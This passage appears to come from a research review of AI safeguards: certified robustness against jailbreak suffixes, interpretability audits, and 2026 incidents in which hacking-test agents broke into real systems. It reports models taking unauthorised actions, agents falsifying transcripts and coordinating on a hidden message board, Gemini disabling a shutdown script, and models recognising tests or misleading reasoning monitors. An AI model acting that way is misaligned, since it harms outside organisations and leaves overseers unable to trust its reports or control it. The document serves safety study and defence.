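The estimates pA and pB improve with the number of copies. If all of 100 copies receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 in a problem with two classes and σ = 0.5. If all of 10,000 copies do, the radius is 1.60. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that smoothing typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per input. They calculated that 100 to 1,000 times fewer could be enough with little loss, but they added noise only to images and left the accompanying text unchanged.

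Even classifying 100 noisy copies of every request would be expensive for a product. A classifier that normally adds 1% to the cost of running a model would add 100%. With 10,000 copies, the classifier would cost 100 times as much to run as the model it protects.

### What changes when the input is text

A word can't be changed by 1%, so researchers usually measure changes to text by the number of tokens an attacker adds or replaces. In 2023 attackers found that adding about 20 meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request could make models comply. In response, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called erase-and-check, the first defence with a guarantee against such prompts.

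Suppose a user sends a harmful request of 30 tokens followed by 8 meaningless ones. Erase-and-check first runs a filter on the whole text. It then removes tokens one at a time from the end, up to a limit of 20, and runs the filter after each removal. After eight removals, only the original request is left. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, the procedure flags the text, whatever the extra tokens were.

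The guarantee is easy to measure because the procedure's accuracy under attack cannot fall below the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful requests.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can put the tokens. The table gives the number for a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives.

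| Attack | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens added at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens inserted anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens inserted anywhere | about 1.27 billion |

To guard a 100-token prompt against three separate tokens, the procedure has to check the full prompt, 100 versions with one token missing, 4,950 with two missing and 161,700 with three missing. Kumar and colleagues also tried a much smaller and faster filter, but guarding short prompts against six separate tokens still took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

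Each additional check also adds another chance of a false positive. In the easiest case, with tokens added only at the end, the Llama 2 version correctly passed about 97% of safe prompts. At that rate it would block about 30,000 of every million harmless requests, roughly 60 times as many as Anthropic's newest Constitutional Classifiers refused. The inventors suggested that many applications might not need a guarantee. They offered a faster version without one, which checks a random 30% of the shortened texts and detected more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each.

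Smoothing can also protect against replaced tokens. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to detect harmful requests and tested it on 50. For each request, they took a million noisy samples, in which each token had a 10% chance of being swapped for a random one. On average, they could guarantee that the detector would still flag a request after an attacker replaced about two tokens (2.02).

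Even this result required a very sensitive detector. It flagged a request if the noisy copies' average score was at least 0.000046 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 46 alarms per million copies. When the team recalculated six configurations with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero. The researchers had chosen the low threshold using harmless prompts, but they did not independently measure how many false positives it would cause.

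Better mathematics could not increase the radius much for such short requests. Replacing a few important words can make a harmful request harmless, and a correct detector should then stop flagging it. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an attacker could replace an average of 2.12 tokens per request before the harmful meaning might disappear, which is only slightly more than the certified radius. Longer texts leave more room for improvement. When the team repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius for a detector based on Llama 3 reached only about 6.6.

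Rewording is a harder problem because no radius measured in replaced tokens can reliably separate harmful rewordings from harmless questions. Changing two words turns "How do I break into my neighbour's wifi?" into the harmless "How do I log into my own wifi?" But "Which tool gets me online through next door's router without a password?" has the same harmful purpose as the original and shares hardly any words with it. A radius large enough to include that question would also include the harmless one, along with countless unrelated sentences.

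Real attackers reword their requests. A guarantee covering two replaced tokens would not have covered the attacks rewritten as stories, which often got past Google's probe. Developers who do not use certified detectors are therefore not neglecting a method that already solves their problem. University researchers, not OpenAI, ran the GPT-4o experiment, so it does not count as adoption.

### The size of the networks

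The proofs also become harder as networks grow. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest for verification tools. For each task, a tool has to prove that a network has a certain property or find an input that violates it. The table compares some of the competition's networks with other models.

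| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Sentence classifier in the competition | 4,000 |
| Transformers for classifying images in the competition | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| VGGNet-16, the competition's largest image classifier | 138 million |
| LipNeXt image classifiers | 1 to 2 billion |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 tasks in the main track. It proved the property in 1,493 and found a counterexample in 1,082. The main track did not include VGGNet-16 or the image-classifying transformers, because fewer than half of the participants voted for them. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The ones in the competition had only two or three layers because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. They classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

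Some counterexamples in the competition worked on one kind of computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A developer that runs a model on several kinds of chip would need a proof that allows for these differences.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached billions of parameters with a network designed to be easy to certify. The design ensures that the output changes by at most K times the change in the input. If a two-class model gives the score f(x), whose sign determines the class, then no input change smaller than |f(x)|/K can change the class. This distance is the certified radius. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a limit for the whole network, but in an ordinary network the product can be enormous. If each of 32 layers could double a change, K would be about 4.3 billion and the radius practically zero. In LipNeXt, K is 1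 because no layer can enlarge a change.

The larger of their two models correctly classified 57.0% of images in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, and was both correct and certified within a radius of 0.14 on 41.2%. A version trained for a radius of 1 was certified on 22.4%, 8 percentage points better than the previous best result for this type of method, but the larger guarantee lowered ordinary accuracy to 41.0%.

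These models are not transformers. Hu and colleagues replaced attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, because it has no simple limit on how much it can enlarge a change in its input. Their models instead shift parts of the data to neighbouring positions. The result shows that size alone need not prevent certification, but a developer would have to replace a central part of an existing language model to apply the method.

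Another approach is to verify only a small final part of the system, as with the competition's sentence classifier. An unverified language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers reworded sentences automatically and drew a box around the numbers for all versions of the same sentence. The tools then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. This comes closer to covering everything with the same meaning, but a new rewording can still fall outside the box.

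Kezins and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers for toxic text, the largest of which they had built from a model with eight billion parameters. They drew boxes around the activations that 10,000 toxic texts produced just before the classifier's final step. Like a linear probe, that step adds up weighted activations, here together with a constant, and it converts the sum into a probability. The lowest possible sum in a box is therefore easy to calculate exactly:

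lowest sum = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where wᵢ is the weight for activation i, lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values of that activation in the box, and b is the constant. If even this sum is above the classifier's threshold, the whole box is certified.

None of the three classifiers passed, because every set of boxes contained points that the classifier would label harmless. The researchers could not convert these points back into text, and perhaps no text produces them, so the result does not prove that an attacker could exploit them. A pass would also have applied only to points inside the boxes. For the largest classifier, a single box around the toxic examples contained only 23% of new toxic examples.

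### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that even a valid certificate can mislead the people who rely on it, because it does not show whether someone has already tampered with the input. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign so that a model classifies it as a speed limit sign. Smoothing can certify the altered picture too, and the certificate then guarantees that small further changes will not correct the mistake.

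Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75% of the votes. With two classes and σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a radius of 0.34, although the classifier is useless. An attacker who can see the radius also learns where not to search for a successful change. A guarantee against small changes to pixel values generally does not cover a rotated image. The team worries that customers will take the word "guarantee" literally and neglect other defences.

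They accept that partial protection is better than none but think it is likely to create false confidence. A stronger reply is that their main argument applies to certificates for inputs of unknown origin, whereas researchers running a test can certify requests they already know are harmful. Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of such requests, which means that no added ending of up to 20 tokens could have hidden them from the procedure. This guarantee starts from the original request and covers all these altered versions, so it holds even when the text that arrives has been tampered with in this way.

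Certificates can also show when results from ordinary attack tests are misleading. Chen and colleagues tested a defence that rejects text that looks like gibberish. On one model it stopped all 50 attacks when the attacker had prepared them without knowing about the defence, but almost none when the attacker could optimise against it. Defences that randomly change the input still stopped 62% to 88% of these stronger attacks. The researchers thought these figures were far too optimistic, because the randomness makes successful attacks harder to find without removing them. An attacker with 20 extra tokens can change the apparent meaning of a request, for example by adding an instruction to refuse it and explain the danger. The small certified radii are a reason not to trust the high scores.

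This is a good reason to continue the research, but not to put today's certificates into products. Continuing work on language models includes *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), which proposes randomly removing parts of the user's request while keeping the developer's instructions fixed. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses conversations with several turns, and *C-SafeGen* (2026) addresses the text a model generates.

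### Proofs about the software around a model

Mathematical proof has advanced much faster for ordinary software. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One set of proofs, for a library for RISC-V chips, establishes that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

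Formal verification used to take people years. The seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. AI can speed up this work because its invalid proofs do no harm. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the AI tries again. He expected this to make verification cheap enough for much more software.

Programmers can prove properties of conventional software because they can state those properties exactly. For example, "the program never reads memory outside its assigned area" has a precise meaning for every input. "The model never helps with a harmful request" has no such precise meaning, which Kezins and colleagues identify as a basic obstacle to verifying safeguards. A proof checker can confirm that a proof matches its specification, but not that the specification defines harm correctly.

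Verified software can make AI systems safer. For example, a proof can rule out a particular memory error in the surrounding code that might let an agent escape its sandbox. But verified libraries run around models or in other products, and their proofs do not cover the behaviour of Claude or any other model. A model could give a user dangerous instructions even if every verified library worked correctly.

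## Whether interpretability has changed how models are trained or released

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It could expose faults that tests miss, which matters because nobody can yet prove that a language model behaves well. A developer can use interpretability to change how it trains a model, inform a release decision, monitor a model in use, or explain an incident. Most of the public evidence of these uses comes from Anthropic, and it is much stronger for audits before release and incident investigations than for training.

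### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which put a model in situations that tempt it to misbehave and measure how often it does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) reports that the rate of misalignment had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so the perfect score might not show how it would act in a situation it believed was real.

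Anthropic's interpretability researchers investigated this by weakening the recognition inside the model. A concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers. One way to find the direction is to compare the model's activations on contrasting prompts. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, gives the example of prompts that introduce a scenario as either fictional or real. The direction is the difference between the averages:

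v = (average activations for fictional prompts) − (average activations for real prompts)

While the model responds to a test, the researchers replace its activations x with

x′ = x − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. The model then computes the rest of its response from x′. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the averages are (5, 2) for fictional prompts and (2, 3) for real ones, v is (3, −1). If a test produces the activations (6, 2), subtracting v once gives (3, 3), which is much closer to the average for real prompts. This technique, called steering, requires no retraining. If α is too small, the model still recognises the test, and if α is too large, the model may write nonsense.

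The researchers also took directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and, for each token, a strength fᵢ of zero or more. The autoencoder tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths. In a simple version, training minimises

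loss = ‖x − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where ‖x − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² is the reconstruction error and λ sets the penalty for active features. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should mean. Researchers work that out afterwards, for example by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly. They can then suppress a feature by subtracting its direction.

One of Sonnet 4.5's features, which Anthropic labelled "Fake or suspicious content", responded more strongly to temptation tests as training progressed. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes tests in which researchers suppressed this feature. In one test, the model had to improve a content filter and had access to 4.1 million samples of user data marked "do not use". The unmodified model left the data alone. With the feature suppressed, the model used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy.

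In another test, the model managed a mine that was polluting the water of nearby villages. The unmodified model wrote that this appeared to be a test and refused to take part. With the feature suppressed, the model kept maximising production even after a clinic reported 47 cases of acute poisoning.

Smith and colleagues report that steering raised the measured rate of misalignment to about 8%. They concluded that the tests had been measuring the model's ability to recognise tests, not its alignment. Anthropic was more cautious and attributed the improvement during training to several causes, some unrelated to recognising tests. The researchers also checked four of the features against the model's natural behaviour in 1,000 responses from an earlier version, and found that they predicted misaligned responses better than chance, but only weakly.

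The true rate of misalignment could be higher or lower than 8%, because steering only partly removed the model's recognition that it was being tested, and changing a model's activations can disturb its behaviour in other ways. The result also does not show that the model was deliberately deceiving its testers, since Anthropic noted that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

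### Effects on release and training

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and judged it very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems yet. The audit supported that judgement in one respect, because the model behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 in every steering experiment, and usually better. As Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* points out, the results therefore do not suggest that the model was secretly misaligned.

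The audit clearly changed what Anthropic reported, giving readers more reason to doubt the perfect score, but less clearly changed the decision to release the model. In the system card's conclusions, Anthropic calls for more realistic tests but mentions no change to the model or its launch. Anthropic might have delayed the release if steering had made Sonnet 4.5 much worse than its predecessors, in which case the audit was a real check that the model passed. Outsiders cannot tell, because Anthropic did not say what result would have stopped the launch.

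In the same card, Anthropic recommended that audits of a model's internals become a standard part of testing before release. It has continued to do such audits, and its researchers used natural language autoencoders in the one for Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes these as two copies of a language model trained together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The tool revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 appeared to recognise that it was being tested but did not write this in its output. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

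Anthropic also examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that interpretability tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was breaking rules. Mythos Preview also seemed to recognise tests even more than Opus 4.6 did, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Anthropic has audited at least three models, so its use of interpretability before release gets the grade "standing use on some products", although the particular methods have changed.

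There is much less evidence that interpretability has changed training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote that their tool helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviours in Opus 4.6, and a diagnosis can lead developers to correct the training data. Researchers have also tried more direct methods, such as removing the direction that represents an unwanted concept while a model trains.

Developers also have a reason to be careful about using interpretability tools in training. If a company trains a model until a detector no longer finds bad intentions, the model may lose the intentions, or it may learn to represent them in a way the detector misses. In the second case, the company would have made one of its tools for checking the model unreliable.

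There is even less evidence about OpenAI. The company held talks with the interpretability startup Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, and later chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. This shows that OpenAI is interested in the field, but not that it has changed a model because of interpretability research.

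### Investigating the incidents of 2026

Anthropic made unusually detailed use of interpretability after several Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

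In July 2026 Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that view in September and acknowledged that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

Much of the evidence for the new view came from experiments on behaviour. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly made that judgement in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but was about as likely to continue. It abandoned the original attack only when a message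 stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

The investigators then compared the model's statements with its activations. Besides natural language autoencoders, they used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. If activations resemble those that usually come before "perhaps", for example, the model may be representing uncertainty that it does not express. The table shows the main results for Mythos 5 and for an internal research model that broke into other companies' systems.

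| What the investigators looked for | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of uncertainty while Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated | Template lens | 11.6% of tokens, against 8.2% in comparison text |
| Signs that Mythos 5 represented the surroundings as real while calling them simulated | Natural language autoencoder | 44 of 234 actions |
| Signs of rationalisation when Mythos 5 answered questions about harm | Natural language autoencoder | 103 of 2,430 answers |
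| Signs of rationalisation when the research model said it would stop if the target were real, but continued | Natural language autoencoder | 10 of 210 answers |

Anthropic considered these results only weak evidence that the models' statements differed from their internal states. Natural language autoencoders can invent explanations, and even an accurate explanation can be ambiguous. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the argument the model is writing. The investigators found no reliable sign of rationalisation in the answers where the research model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. Those answers are a useful comparison, but there were only 10 of them out of 210.

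Anthropic trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than the interpretability results, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The behavioural experiments alone would probably have justified most of its conclusions. Anthropic did not find a definitive cause of these behaviours in its training, but it has since added tests for them before release, including a misconfigured hacking exercise.

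Anthropic's interpretability team also helped investigate a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 test runs there, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

The published investigations of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face relied on evidence other than interpretability. METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either. OpenAI may have examined the internals of the main model involved without reporting it, but METR could not run that model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either.

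An investigation that relies on transcripts can be misled if agents can change them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Interpretability would not necessarily have solved this problem, because investigators need both the model and an accurate transcript to recompute the model's activations, unless the developer saved them during the incident.

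### Monitoring models in use

Google uses activation probes to detect users' attempts at cyberattacks. Detecting misbehaviour by the model itself is harder, and companies still rely heavily on monitoring its actions and written reasoning.

The PyPI incident exposed a weakness in that approach. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they caught all the main incidents except the one involving Mythos 5, whose reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. Other safeguards would have worked, including Anthropic's usual classifiers against hacking, which it had switched off for the exercise. An accurate reading of the model's activations might also have helped, but the weak results in the investigation cast doubt on whether current tools could reliably provide one.

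Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes monitoring models' activations as increasingly urgent because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The update lists improving, evaluating and deploying activation monitors as a priority, but this does not establish that Anthropic already uses them to detect misaligned behaviour in its products.

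### Why sparse autoencoders disappointed DeepMind

Researchers originally hoped that sparse autoencoders would do much more than provide directions for steering. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, part of an overview of AI safety research, describes the aim as splitting a model's activations into basic components and using them to identify deception and other misbehaviour. If this worked well enough, researchers could look up what a model was representing in any situation instead of building a new detector for each concern.

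Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team showed that the method could work at the scale of frontier models and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. But Smith and colleagues, who are on the team, later wrote that they had learned little from these measurements about whether the method was useful.

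An autoencoder's training loss is its reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of its feature strengths, and a lower loss is better. Suppose one autoencoder has an error of 10 and feature strengths that add up to 40, while another has an error of 4 and strengths that add up to 60. If λ is 0.1, their losses are 14 and 10, so the more accurate one scores better. If λ is 0.5, their losses are 30 and 34, so the less accurate one scores better. Neither comparison shows which autoencoder would be better at detecting deception.

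The team learned more from practical tasks. Contrary to its expectations, a classifier that used a few understandable features mostly did no better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. Sparse autoencoders also performed poorly at removing knowledge from models. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, their features worked no better than directions from contrasting prompts, although far more research had gone into sparse autoencoders.

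This is less surprising given that a probe learns from labelled examples of the one thing it has to detect. A sparse autoencoder has to represent everything in the activations without labels, so it may spread a concept over several features or lose part of it in the reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues concluded that researchers who know what they are looking for should usually build a set of examples instead of using a sparse autoencoder.

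Sparse autoencoders were more useful when researchers did not know what to look for. They helped researchers extract a hidden goal from a model and discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. The "Fake or suspicious content" feature is a similar case, since it stood out when Anthropic compared versions of Sonnet 4.5 from different points in training. DeepMind's team made the method a lower priority but did not give it up entirely. Anthropic was still working on it in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a variant that averages over a turn of a conversation.

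### The change of priorities at DeepMind and Anthropic

Disappointment with sparse autoencoders contributed to a wider change at DeepMind. In December 2025 the interpretability team announced that it had turned from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks to solving specific safety problems. Smith and colleagues recommended choosing a task with a measurable result that indicates progress towards a larger goal, and trying simple methods first, including ones that do not use activations. They still allowed open-ended exploration, but advised reviewing it after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks.

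In one example of this approach, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they wrote in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there because they had answered the question without any interpretability tools.

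The new approach may already have helped with adoption. Kramár and Engels, who led the work on Gemini's probes, co-wrote the announcement. Their paper on the probes followed a month later and compared simple methods on a practical task, as the announcement recommended. But work on the probes may have begun before the change, so the timing is only weak evidence.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey wrote that the team had focused on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the concern about unwritten reasoning. Another was the growing need to investigate incidents and explain them to the public, since these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to predict how training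 will affect a model's alignment. It still does some basic research, including work on how models generalise from their training.

The two teams work somewhat differently. According to Smith and colleagues, Lindsey thinks measurable tasks are useful for checking a finding but not especially helpful while looking for it. His team tends to explore a puzzling behaviour with many tools until they understand it. Smith and colleagues see the Sonnet 4.5 audit as an example of this approach and praise its results, but they doubt that most researchers could succeed with so little structure.

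### The case for full understanding

Some researchers still think interpretability should aim to explain completely how models work. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work in this area, and classifies the research as aimed at the worst case. One such case would be a model that hides its intentions. A probe for a known kind of deception could miss a new kind, but someone who understood the whole computation would not have to guess in advance what to look for.

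In reply to DeepMind's announcement, one researcher argued that scientists can rarely predict how their most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its later applications, let alone results within ten years. If interpretability researchers pursue only tasks they can measure now, they may never develop the theory that would make much harder tasks possible.

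The practical approach could also remove what makes the field distinctive. Few AI researchers can study a model's internal computation, whereas many can read its reasoning or edit a prompt. Smith and colleagues agreed that their broader programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, but they thought the name mattered less than applying interpretability researchers' skills to important problems.

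The team argued that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, and that researchers are drawn to basic science more than its likely value justifies. It did not call for an end to ambitious research, and its members disagreed about how much of it there should be. Another reply to the announcement defended gradual improvements as the source of most progress in the world.

The goal of full understanding is a strong reason to keep some long-term research, but that research may not succeed in time. The record of sparse autoencoders also suggests that a method can improve for years by its own measures without becoming much more useful. Results on practical tasks can mislead too, because a detector can score well for the wrong reason. Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly considers lying. It could pass a test full of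 such cases and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

A measurable task can also test understanding directly. In one kind of experiment, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal and ask others to discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents the similar task of investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those with other tools, and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data. Researchers can check the answers in these experiments because they know what they planted, but they could not do this for a goal that had developed unnoticed in ordinary training.

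## Safeguards used on public products but not inside the company

A company can use a safeguard on every product it sells but leave it off in its own tests and research. The adoption grades do not show this gap because they count products. The gap had serious consequences in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Both companies had left off safeguards they used for customers.

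### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company meant its agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a message board, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and 700 that joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

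In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, the standard instructions that steer customers' models, or the Auto-review check on agents' actions. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these covered many training runs and most staff use of coding agents, but not these tests.

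OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, incidents that Anthropic later investigated partly with interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had received their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions. Irregular, an outside company, ran the misconfigured test environment, and neither company had noticed the error. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

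Both OpenAI and Anthropic protected some internal use by monitoring their staff's coding agents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its earlier work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

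### Why companies leave safeguards off

Both companies explained that a capability test has to measure what a model can do without restrictions. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but a classifier interrupts 50 of the successful attempts. It would score 10%, and the company might conclude that the model needs only weak protection. Someone who later got around the classifier would have a far more capable model than the company expected.

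This is a good reason not to block the behaviour under test, but it doesn't justify going without monitoring, since a monitor that only records a run or alerts a person leaves the score at 60%. A classifier can also block some actions without spoiling the test, by allowing attacks on the test's own targets and stopping only attempts to leave the test environment. Those attempts can be blocked because a solution that an agent steals from outside does not measure the intended skill.

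Research tools also change much faster than products. A company has a limited number of products to protect, but its researchers keep building new environments for training and testing, and someone has to connect each one to the safeguards. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. Constant change makes monitoring harder and blocking harder still, because a faulty block can ruin an experiment, while a faulty monitor usually only loses information. But the pace of change is a weak excuse for leaving hacking tests unmonitored, since the company knows in advance that they are risky.

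A company has more reason to trust its staff than its customers. Anthropic's hacking classifiers are meant to stop people from using Claude to harm others, which an employee running an approved test is unlikely to try. That trust can justify exempting staff from blocking, but not switching off monitoring of the model, because no employee asked the agents to attack real organisations. Trusted people also make mistakes, and Anthropic is now building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

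Monitoring does create extra work. The six harmful runs Anthropic found were about one in every 23,500. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, staff would check about 141 false alarms to find those six. Anthropic also had to modify the classifier it uses during training so that it would not reward evasion.

Computing power was probably not the main obstacle. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts within weeks. The first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access and passed about 2% of the transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found no further incidents of similar severity.

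### Whether the safeguards would have prevented the break-ins

Anthropic tested several safeguards on transcripts of the first three incidents. The hacking classifiers it uses on public products would have stopped all three, but they would also have stopped the tests. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. This is good evidence that a customer would struggle to carry out such an attack with Claude, but it does not show that Anthropic could have run the same tests safely with the classifiers on.

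The table shows how often each safeguard flagged the models' actions. The classifiers' figures exclude the instructions. A single flag is enough to end a session.

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking classifiers | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto mode, which reviews actions before they run | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | about 1% | about 50% | incident flagged, share not reported |

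Auto mode may have let the research model continue because it is instructed not to block intended hacking exercises. The monitor that reviews transcripts flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when the investigators removed that model's misleading reasoning. But the monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it caused. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would therefore have helped it catch Mythos 5 but prevented it from catching the research model.

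Anthropic's newest monitors catch all of this behaviour. The company built them after the incidents to detect escapes from test environments, so they may be worse at catching other kinds of failure.

OpenAI's results are also encouraging but preliminary. In a new test based on ExploitGym, its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases when they had the instructions and software used in its products. If a hundredfold reduction had applied equally to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would still have joined and could have shared what they discovered. The number might have been lower, since many agents joined only after reading other agents' messages. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript that OpenAI tested.

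The company also found that its current monitors of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this behaviour, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse. METR and Redwood Research did not check the claim in their joint investigation, which did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned fixes.

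Monitoring alerts help only if staff act on them. Forlini concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and had failed to warn the researchers running the test. That is fair for the attack itself, since the company's published timeline shows no alert between 5 and 19 July. But a security tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board and advised that the test did not have to stop.

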